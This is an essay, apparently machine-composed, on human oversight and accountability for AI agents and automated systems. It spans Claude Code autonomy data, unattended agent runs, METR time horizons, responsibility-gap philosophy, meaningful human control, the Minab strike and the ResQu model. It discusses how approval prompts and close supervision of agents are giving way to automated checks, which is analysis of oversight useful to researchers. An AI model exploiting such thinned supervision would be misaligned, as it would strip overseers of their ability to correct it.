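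The same interviews are relevant to the idea that networks are replacing a single chain of command. Air traffic controllers work in sequence, and a choice that suits one can force a worse choice on the next. Researchers on that project imagined software that would negotiate detailed schedules between locations while controllers made the larger decisions. No single supervisor directs such a network, but much of the new interaction would be between machines. A participant in the evacuation project mentioned that automation could also be used to have each staff member watch five times as many cameras. That would save money by spreading supervision more thinly.

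### What users of Claude Code do

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code sessions and a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that run on Anthropic's models, including agents its customers built. In the paper, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

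| Measure | Starting point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action go ahead without approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% among users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| How often Claude Code asked for clarification | On the simplest tasks | More than twice as often on the most complex |
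| Actions with some human involvement, across customers' agents | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. Its reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35% of stops), clarifying a vague request (13%) and seeking approval (11%). People most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. This counts slightly against the idea that changing goals drive interaction, although users can also change their goals between turns, which would not count as an interruption.

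### Interaction or looser supervision

These results can support the claim that control is becoming interactive. New users mostly answer permission requests, whereas experienced users step in without being asked, and the agent stops on its own to consult them. The agent's questions are stronger evidence than the users' interruptions, because a supervisor can also interrupt a machine that never starts an exchange.

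They are equally consistent with a supervisor who has relaxed. Suppose an agent takes ten actions per turn and a user approves each one. Over 100 turns, she approves 1,000 actions and interrupts five times. She then turns approvals off and interrupts nine times over the next 100 turns. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but her total decisions have fallen from 1,005 to 9. How much control she lost depends on how carefully she was reading the requests, and the permission-prompt study suggests that many people hardly read them.

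On complex tasks, the agent can ask more questions even while people take part in a smaller share of its actions, because those tasks can involve many more actions. For example, if a simple task takes ten actions and one question, and a complex one takes 100 actions and three questions, the number of questions triples but the rate per action falls. The figures for questions and for human involvement also describe different products. The 87% and 67% for human involvement are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions mistakenly classified some as having human involvement.

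The table compares newer users with experienced ones, and simple tasks with complex ones, so none of its rows tracks change over time. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at that time, so some users may just have changed a setting they disliked. When a product grows quickly, a real change in habits could also be missing from the average. For example, if 1,000 new users fully auto-approve at a rate of 20% and 1,000 experienced users at 40%, the average is 30%. Another 2,000 new users at 20% would lower it to 25%, though nobody has become more cautious.

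Anthropic's one comparison over time covers its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that supervision is loosening, at least among people who know the tool unusually well. The study as a whole is good evidence that users move from approving actions to watching them, which are both forms of supervisory control. It is weaker evidence that interactive control is spreading, and most of that evidence comes from the agent's questions to users.

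### Work that runs unattended

Coding with AI already leaned towards automation before these changes. In an earlier analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, Anthropic classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, in which the AI performs the task directly, compared with 49% on its ordinary chat service. Moving from a chatbot to an agent seems to reduce back and forth, though people may bring different tasks to each.

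In August 2026 an automated check replaced approval prompts as the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that let some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by roughly one percentage point a week. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leaves research agents running overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. The agents' individual actions are under automatic control overnight, but the engineers still control whether the company uses the results.

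Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle that could produce this trend. Operators who have lost track of a system intervene badly, and their organisation takes this as a reason to automate more, which leaves them even less able to intervene. The replacement of approval prompts partly fits this pattern, but it may also have been a sensible correction, given how the testers performed in the permission-prompt study.

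OpenAI's own agents are also finishing more work alone. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in changed as follows:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed during those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Either way, researchers cannot be watching their agents closely. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents, one at a time, could have watched less than a fifth of their running time.

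The evaluation group METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

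A horizon at which half the attempts fail is too long for most unattended work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark. This is probably right, though figures for work done without intervention may also understate what agents could do alone, because people sometimes step in out of impatience. The gap leaves plenty of work for a human partner at present, but the doubling time is so short that the gap is weak evidence of how long that will last.

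Driverless taxis have moved further towards automatic control, although slower decisions still involve some interaction because the taxis send queries to remote staff. California's freeway ban shows that a government can reverse this shift, at least for a time.

### Which tasks go which way

How easy the work is to check seems to matter more than its length. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker when the work required strategic judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Success rates also vary widely within technical work.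 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

| Kind of task | Likely direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routine code changes with good tests | Through interaction to automatic control | Failures show up quickly and are easy to undo |
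| Choosing a research direction or designing a product | Towards interaction | The person decides what counts as success, often only after seeing a draft |
| Releasing a change to a live system | Automatic preparation, then human approval | The mistake may be costly, and there is time to ask |
| Avoiding a collision | Straight to automatic control | There is no time for an exchange |

Some work at Anthropic already fits the third row. The Rundown AI reports that Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline there, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. This left the engineer with one supervisory decision. In law, medicine and finance, checking an answer can take nearly as much expertise as producing it, so tasks may stay interactive for longer than in software. These trends also depend partly on developers, who can choose to design a capable agent that keeps consulting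 its user.

The amount of interactive work has very probably grown, because many more people now use AI agents. There is no good evidence that its share has grown, and in software the share of unattended work appears to be rising. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions cannot show how common interactive work is, because it leaves out non-interactive use, which the company calls a substantial share of activity.

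Better data would follow the same users and the same kinds of task over time, including unattended runs, and would record who started each exchange and whether the answer changed what the agent did. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes authority to carry out a task from authority to break it into parts, to start new tasks and to change how the team works together. An agent might be given authority to carry out tasks years before it is given authority to change how the team works.

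A company could also have its agent privately guess the user's answer before asking each question. If 99 out of 100 guesses are right and the exceptions are harmless, the questions add little and the task will probably move to automatic control. If even a much better agent keeps failing to predict users' answers, the task depends on something only users can supply and will likely remain interactive.

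Outsiders cannot run such a test because a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and public datasets lean towards casual conversations, as Anthropic's *enabling independent research* acknowledges. In a pilot, Anthropic has let three outside institutions design their own studies of its data. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's code, without any usage data, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it allows. This could show whether users are able to interrupt an agent, but not whether they do so in practice.

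## Does accountability require control?

If more work runs unattended, more accidents will happen when nobody is in a position to prevent them. Philosophers have disagreed for over twenty years about whether it would then be fair to blame anyone. The argument that it may not be has three premises:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had control over it.
2. Control requires both the power to affect the outcome and the knowledge to use that power.
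3. Automation can leave everyone involved without one or the other.

If all three are true, nobody may be to blame for some of the harm that machines cause.

This conclusion is about moral responsibility, so it does not settle who has to explain the harm or pay for it. A railway company, for example, may have to explain a derailment that was nobody's fault.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, so it transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns her house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm using radio signals that take 20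 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the rover drives itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly programmed, and that the rover acted on data it collected on Mars.

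Matthias argues that some machines have to learn by trial and error while people are using them, so mistakes are part of how they work. Human supervision cannot always prevent these mistakes, because the machine may know more than its supervisor or act too fast for her. Supervision may also defeat the machine's purpose. A system that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist would be useless if a pathologist had to check every result. Matthias concludes that society faces a "responsibility gap" and depends on such machines too much to escape it by giving them up.

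In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows the soldiers are surrendering, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person did this, it would be a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns will make choices they did not predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as he does when he fires artillery that may miss, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would not be fitting, because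 it cannot suffer.

Matthias treats the responsibility gap as a problem that society has to manage, while Sparrow treats it as a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for each death, because respect for the enemy requires at least that.

The answer depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons, so his argument applies only to more advanced ones. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument because it relies on an incoherent idea of these weapons. It argues that if a weapon makes genuine decisions, the weapon should be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, its behaviour comes from the people who built and sent it.

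Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers offers a partial reply. A child can make real choices without being mature enough to be responsible for them. If a commander sent children into battle, most people would still blame him for whatever they did there, probably more harshly than if he had sent adults. The children's independence does not excuse him, because he knew about it when he sent them.

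### Testing the first two premises

In an influential account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that blame requires a kind of control they call guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain its two conditions. The person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, and it must be her own. Somebody with a severe fear of open spaces may fail the first condition if the fear keeps her indoors while a neighbour outside needs help. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. To make a way of deciding her own, a person has to recognise that her choices affect others, who may fairly react to them. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't use the coin toss as an excuse for the outcome.

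The coin is a good comparison for a learning machine. A manager who puts such a machine in charge of a building's lifts cannot predict each journey, but she knows that she is relying on something unpredictable.

A person can have guidance control without being able to change the outcome. Suppose a driver deliberately steers at a cyclist, and a faulty motor would have turned the wheel the same way if she had not. She could not have saved him, but she is still to blame for steering at him. The second premise is therefore too strong for harm that a person actively causes.

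The claim that accountability requires control is much more plausible for omissions than for actions. The usual complaint against a supervisor is that she failed to step in. If somebody had disconnected the brakes of the car she was supervising, she could not have stopped it, and we could blame her at most for not trying. As machines do more of the acting, complaints against people will more often be about omissions, and it will matter more whether those people could have changed the outcome.

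The second premise also requires knowledge. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) distinguish losing control over what a system can do from losing understanding of how it will do it. An engineer may give a car the ability to overtake without knowing how it will use that ability on a particular road. But Porter and colleagues point out that ignorance is not always an excuse, since a person who takes too little care to find out is negligent.

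A person can also be accountable without foreseeing the particular accident. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. Matthias thinks we cannot work out who is responsible for this error from statistics about how well such lifts usually perform. But we can use those statistics to establish what the company knew when it installed the lifts. Suppose it runs 1,000 lifts that each make 2,000 journeys a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of stranding somebody on each journey. The company cannot predict which journeys will go wrong, but it should expect about two failures a day. It can fairly be held accountable for accepting that rate, and for not lowering it if it could have done so cheaply.

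Blame can also rest on an earlier choice, as it does with the drunk driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea, known as tracing, to several people. A pilot whose cockpit does not let her avoid a collision can still be to blame if she should have checked for this before she flew. But she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if they did their work badly. Designers should also make it reasonably easy for her to check.

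Tracing an accident back to earlier decisions does not always identify someone to blame. If everyone took reasonable care and the risk was worth taking, the decision that led to the accident was justified despite its result. Such cases leave a real gap in accountability, but they are much rarer than accidents that nobody could have prevented at the last moment.

### When nobody knew enough

The third premise may be true of every individual but false of the organisation they work for. Suppose an engineer knows that a car's camera fails in low sun, and a fleet manager knows that tomorrow's route runs west at dusk. The driver knows neither. None of them could have predicted the crash alone, but the company had all the facts it needed to predict it. The fault may lie with the person whose job was to put the facts together or, if that was nobody's job, with the managers who didn't assign it.

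The Turkish Airlines crash partly fits this pattern. Boeing knew that false altimeter readings could cut engine power, but the pilots who had to cope with this did not. Porter and colleagues note that this "problem of many hands" affects all modern technology. Autonomous machines add to it because, once in use, they may learn from people who had no part in designing them.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further and argue that responsibility arises within networks of people and machines and does not belong to any of them separately. They discuss a wristband that detects signs of stress and alerts a boy with a hand-washing compulsion. His therapists depend on technicians, his parents, and a way of processing sensor data that they barely understand. This convincingly explains why no therapist can foresee everything. But assigning responsibility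 to the network does little to help a family with a complaint, who need to know who will deal with it.

One solution is to make whoever holds a particular role answerable for what a machine does. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what military robots do. Similarly, a government minister may resign over a mistake by officials she has never met. Accepting responsibility in advance makes somebody accountable even when nobody controlled the particular attack. It does not show that the role holder deserves blame for the attack, although they may deserve blame for accepting the role if they had reason to expect atrocities. It also achieves little unless they can obtain the records and order changes.

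Other philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is a serious problem. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, and that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate machines. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who believe in the gap had not made clear when it arises or why it should worry us.

Königs's second challenge is hard to answer outside war. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten people a year and are to blame for eight of the deaths, while driverless cars would kill one person a year, with nobody to blame. Keeping the human drivers so that there is somebody to blame would mean nine more deaths a year. The family of the one victim would still want to know what happened, and a company that never had to explain would have less reason to prevent the next death. Requiring the company to explain each death can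 meet both concerns, even when nobody is to blame.

Matthias has changed his emphasis since 2004. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules. On this view, part of the problem is that those who ought to be held accountable are powerful enough to refuse.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners wanted a rule that would prevent accountability gaps. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons, though it still has no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used guidance control to develop two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

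The first condition is tracking. A system, including the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well but was relying on the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that stops for pedestrians only because they are on marked crossings is not responding to the reason for stopping, and may hit somebody who crosses elsewhere.

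The second condition, tracing, is here a requirement on how people design and use the system. At least one person involved must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, because no one in either group understands both.

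Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a person to be able to intervene at the time. A driverless car that cannot safely share a road with cyclists might be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. Meaningful human control therefore differs from a control mode, since an automatic system can have it and a supervised one can lack it. It also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is clearly to blame because he or she has meaningful control of it.

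Cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front is a supervised system. Some aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that, unlike TCAS, turn the aircraft automatically, but the pilot can override them. These systems are interactive because either the pilot or the system can start a manoeuvre.

| Condition | Cruise control that a driver supervises | Collision avoidance that a pilot can override |
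|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Holds while the car does what safety requires or the driver can correct it; fails if the car misses a stationary lorry two seconds ahead | Holds if the system reliably avoids other aircraft, and the pilot can overrule it for reasons it cannot take into account |
| Tracing | Holds if the driver understands the car's limits and her duty to watch; fails if she overestimates the car and its engineers leave safety to her | Holds if the pilot understands the system and when to overrule it, and could check it before flying |

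The interactive system has an advantage in tracking, because the pilot and the computer can each respond to something the other misses. For example, the pilot may see that the other aircraft is ignoring its own system. But she may overrule the computer by mistake and cause a collision it would have prevented. For that reason, pilots normally defer to the computer in split-second emergencies.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest new training and licensing for drivers of supervised cars, and research on whether drivers can and will do what the design requires of them. Training would help with tracing by improving the driver's understanding, but it would not give the driver time to avoid the lorry.

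Both conditions leave room for dispute. A passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian want a car to respond to different reasons, and somebody has to decide whose count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral judgement, so two honest inspectors could disagree about the same car. Tracing has a more practical weakness. It is meant to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent harm, but as worded it requires only understanding. A company could try to satisfy it by appointing a well-informed safety officer with no authority to stop the product.

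### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make power an explicit requirement. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", as is the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.
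- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, the risk and what she can do about it.
- **Self-control.** She can choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted person may be unable to, and so may somebody whose job is so dull that her attention inevitably wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must both hire the apparently best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may have conflicting aims.

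Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires the first three conditions for effective oversight, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An organisation that gives somebody the title of overseer but not the time or information to do the job therefore gets little protection from her and cannot fairly blame her when something goes wrong.

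The remote agent had causal power, since the driverless taxi drove on after the agent told it that a school bus had no active signals. Whether the agent had epistemic access depends on what the images showed and whether they were up to date. If they clearly showed flashing lights, the agent made a mistake, and it is fair to ask the agent to explain it. If they did not, the company's choice of images and questions deserves more attention.

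All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions also need to be supplemented by tracing responsibility back to earlier choices. An overseer who skips her training may lack the knowledge to recognise a fault, but that should not excuse her. People seem sensitive to whether they have real options. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

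### The moral crumple zone

If nobody is obviously to blame for an accident, people may blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that protects the people inside in a crash. She points out that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the companies behind it, while the operator takes the blame.

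One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it did not recover. The pilots made mistakes, but an account that begins with those mistakes omits that automation had left them with little practice in that kind of flying, and that they had to take over at a difficult moment.

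Approval steps can also create moral crumple zones. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, in a system not designed to respect their judgement. This gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". It also puts the approver's name in the record, so an investigator will find it before the name of whoever set the time limit.

Elish's cases show how an operator can end up with the blame, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Official investigators do not always find fault only with the operator. In their reports on Überlingen and flight 1951, they found fault with companies as well as crews.

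The term can also lead people to excuse too much. The crew of flight 1951 had little control over the autothrottle's response to a false reading, but they could have abandoned the approach, as their airline's rules required. Judging whether the person nearest to an accident is to blame still requires asking what she could have done.

### Should accountability move with control?

According to Marsden's summary, the academics and practitioners at the 2011 NeTWork workshop, organised by Grote and Weyer, concluded that when control moves from operators to designers and the organisations that run the systems, accountability should move with it. Their conclusion rests on argument rather than on any measured effect on safety.

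The principle works best when applied to one function at a time. If a level 2 car fails to see a stationary lorry, the driver should answer for what she controlled, such as looking at her phone or driving too fast in fog. The carmaker should answer for what its sensors could detect, how much warning they gave, and whether its advertising encouraged her to look away. If she was driving for a company, that company should answer for her training and hours. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, and holding the carmaker responsible does not have to reduce the driver's responsibility.

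The main objection is that people on the front line may become careless if they expect somebody else to answer for accidents. Some evidence supports this concern. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer automation bias errors, and Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable can make overseers more attentive.

But they point out that it can also discourage people from overruling a machine, just as the fear of losing her job discouraged the doctor from overruling the computer's recommendation. Even having to write a report may deter an overseer who suspects a mistake but can't explain why. Someone who expects punishment for every bad outcome also has a reason to keep quiet about faults.

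The objection is therefore stronger against removing accountability from operators than against moving part of it. A driver can remain fully accountable for watching the road without answering for a collision that no driver could have prevented. This may even encourage care, because she will be judged on something she can change through effort. The harder problem is that the driver and the company may disagree about where her control ended. A company that designed the system and holds its records can usually argue its case better than the driver can, so moving accountability also requires giving investigators access to those records.

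### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation.

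The American forces used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir that incorporates AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, the strike was formally under supervisory control.

Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) relays their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, listing flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes. The openly partisan newsletter's headline blames only AI, although the account gives several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

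The Pentagon has not settled the matter. Investigators began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes demands in July for the inquiry's results. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

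Newsweek also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school. One team could not have examined that many targets properly, but 50 teams working in parallel could have spent about 72 minutes on each. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war.

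Time may not have been the main problem. A person looking at an old image could have an hour to decide and full power to refuse, and still not know that the building was a school. Sparrow anticipated this in 2007, when he wrote that a version of his problem arises even if people have the last word, as long as they rely crucially on an AI's decisions. For similar reasons, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* considers it too loose a test to require only an operator "in the kill chain".

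If the officials' account is right, however, Minab is not a clear case of a responsibility gap, because people decided to cut staff, allowed old images to remain in use, and chose how far to rely on Maven's recommendations. Officials also spoke of ignored warnings, according to Newsweek. The people who made these choices may have been able to foresee that mistakes would become more likely. Whether they are to blame depends on what they knew and what alternatives they had. The person who approved the strike may also be to blame, if the age of the images was on the screen or a simple check would have revealed the school.

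Even the companies involved may not know enough to explain what happened. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

The Pentagon can question the people involved and examine its own records, but so far it has not given the public or the victims' families an explanation. This is a more ordinary failure of accountability than the one philosophers feared. An adequate explanation would name the person who approved the strike and establish how old the images were, who knew their age, and what the approver could have checked before the missiles were launched.

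## Measuring responsibility, felt control and blame

Knowing who approved an attack does not show how much the approval contributed to it. An officer who approves every target a machine recommends may hold the same post and press the same button as one who rejects half of them. Researchers have tried to measure such differences in three ways, which often give conflicting results: calculating a person's share of responsibility for a series of decisions, asking people how much control they felt, and asking onlookers whom they blame.

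### Calculating a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility by how much of the variation in an outcome is left to the person once we know what the machine did. They measure variation by entropy, the information theorist Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin that always lands heads has none. If Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's advice,

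person's share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before we see the advice, and H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The full definition takes into account everything the machine sensed, analysed and selected, but it reduces to this when the machine adds only a single recommendation to the decision.

Suppose an insurance examiner pays half of all claims and refuses the other half, and a machine recommends one or the other each time. H(Z) is then one bit. If she departs from the advice 10% of the time, equally often in each direction,

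H(Z given Y) = −0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47

and her share is about 47%.

| How often she departs from the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 10% of the time | 47% |
| 50% of the time | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

At first her share rises much faster than her rate of disagreement, because rare departures are hard to predict. When she disagrees 50% of the time, the advice doesn't help us predict what she will do. If she always does the opposite of the machine's advice, we can predict her choices perfectly from it, so her share falls back to zero.

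### What the share leaves out

An examiner who always agrees with the advice has a share of zero, whether she reads every file and could refuse any claim or never opens a file at all. An examiner who ignores the advice and decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%.

The share also doesn't depend on whether the examiner's disagreements with the machine are correct. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, an examiner who departs from its advice in exactly those cases gets every claim right, while one who departs from it in a random 1% of cases gets about 98% right. Both have a share of 8%.

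The formula also counts any agreement between the examiner and the machine as the machine's contribution. Even if the examiner would have reached the same answers alone, her share is small because the machine's advice predicts them. Douer and Meyer describe the measure as the person's unique contribution, which is a better name than "responsibility".

The result can also depend on what we count as the machine's part. If a user approves 97 of every 100 permission requests from an AI agent, and Y records only that the agent asked, then Y is the same for every request. It therefore cannot help predict which three she refuses, and her share is 100%.

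Douer and Meyer discuss a different measure, which applies to a single past event, but reject it for their purpose. It gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If the examiner's refusal alone would have stopped a payment, N is 0 and her score is 1. If three examiners decide by majority and all vote to pay, one of the others would have to switch before her vote mattered, so her score is 1/2. By this measure, an examiner who always agrees is fully responsible for every payment she could have stopped on her own.

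The two measures suit different purposes. Douer and Meyer want to help designers predict how much a person will contribute over many future decisions, and an average is useful for that. The other measure is more useful to someone investigating a single accident, because a low average is little help in judging whether the person could have prevented that accident.

The ResQu model also does not account for time. Douer and Meyer find that an operator can have the same share of responsibility whether the system requires her approval or allows her a veto, despite the causal difference that Baum and Laux point out. The shares match only if she makes the same choices in both cases.

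### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer apply their model to an imaginary weapon that detects and classifies possible targets but leaves the final decision on each attack to an operator. They assume that she is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information of her own. Her share of the responsibility then depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects.

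If the machine is more than twice as good at the task as the person using it, her share of the responsibility falls below 20%, and if it is three times as good, her share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, since poor advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

The operator's share of responsibility also depends on her priorities. If the designers built the machine to avoid missing targets and she is far more worried about hitting civilians, she has reason to discount its advice even though it identifies targets better than she does. When the machine is three times as good as she is, a very large difference in priorities raises her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

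Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that she will affect the outcome, which follows from their calculation. But a low share of responsibility does not mean that anybody did anything wrong, because an operator with a very good machine should usually follow it.

### Calculated, observed and felt shares

People do not always follow accurate advice from a machine. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as factory inspectors. Each student judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green square showed a machine's classification. For half of the students, defective and intact items were hard to tell apart because their lengths overlapped so much. Every student used both a weak machine, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one,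 which was right 87% of the time.

The calculated share in the table is the share a perfectly rational student would have had. The observed share is calculated with the same formula from what the students did. The felt contribution averages their answers to three questions about how much they had relied on the machine and how much it had added, scored so that 7 means the student contributed most.

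| Student's ability | Machine | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model was least accurate for weak students with a strong machine. These students overrated their own judgement and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the machine every time. A second experiment with 30 other students gave nearly the same result, an observed share of 43% against a calculated 12%. A larger human share can therefore mean worse decisions, so a regulator who set a minimum share would sometimes cause more mistakes.

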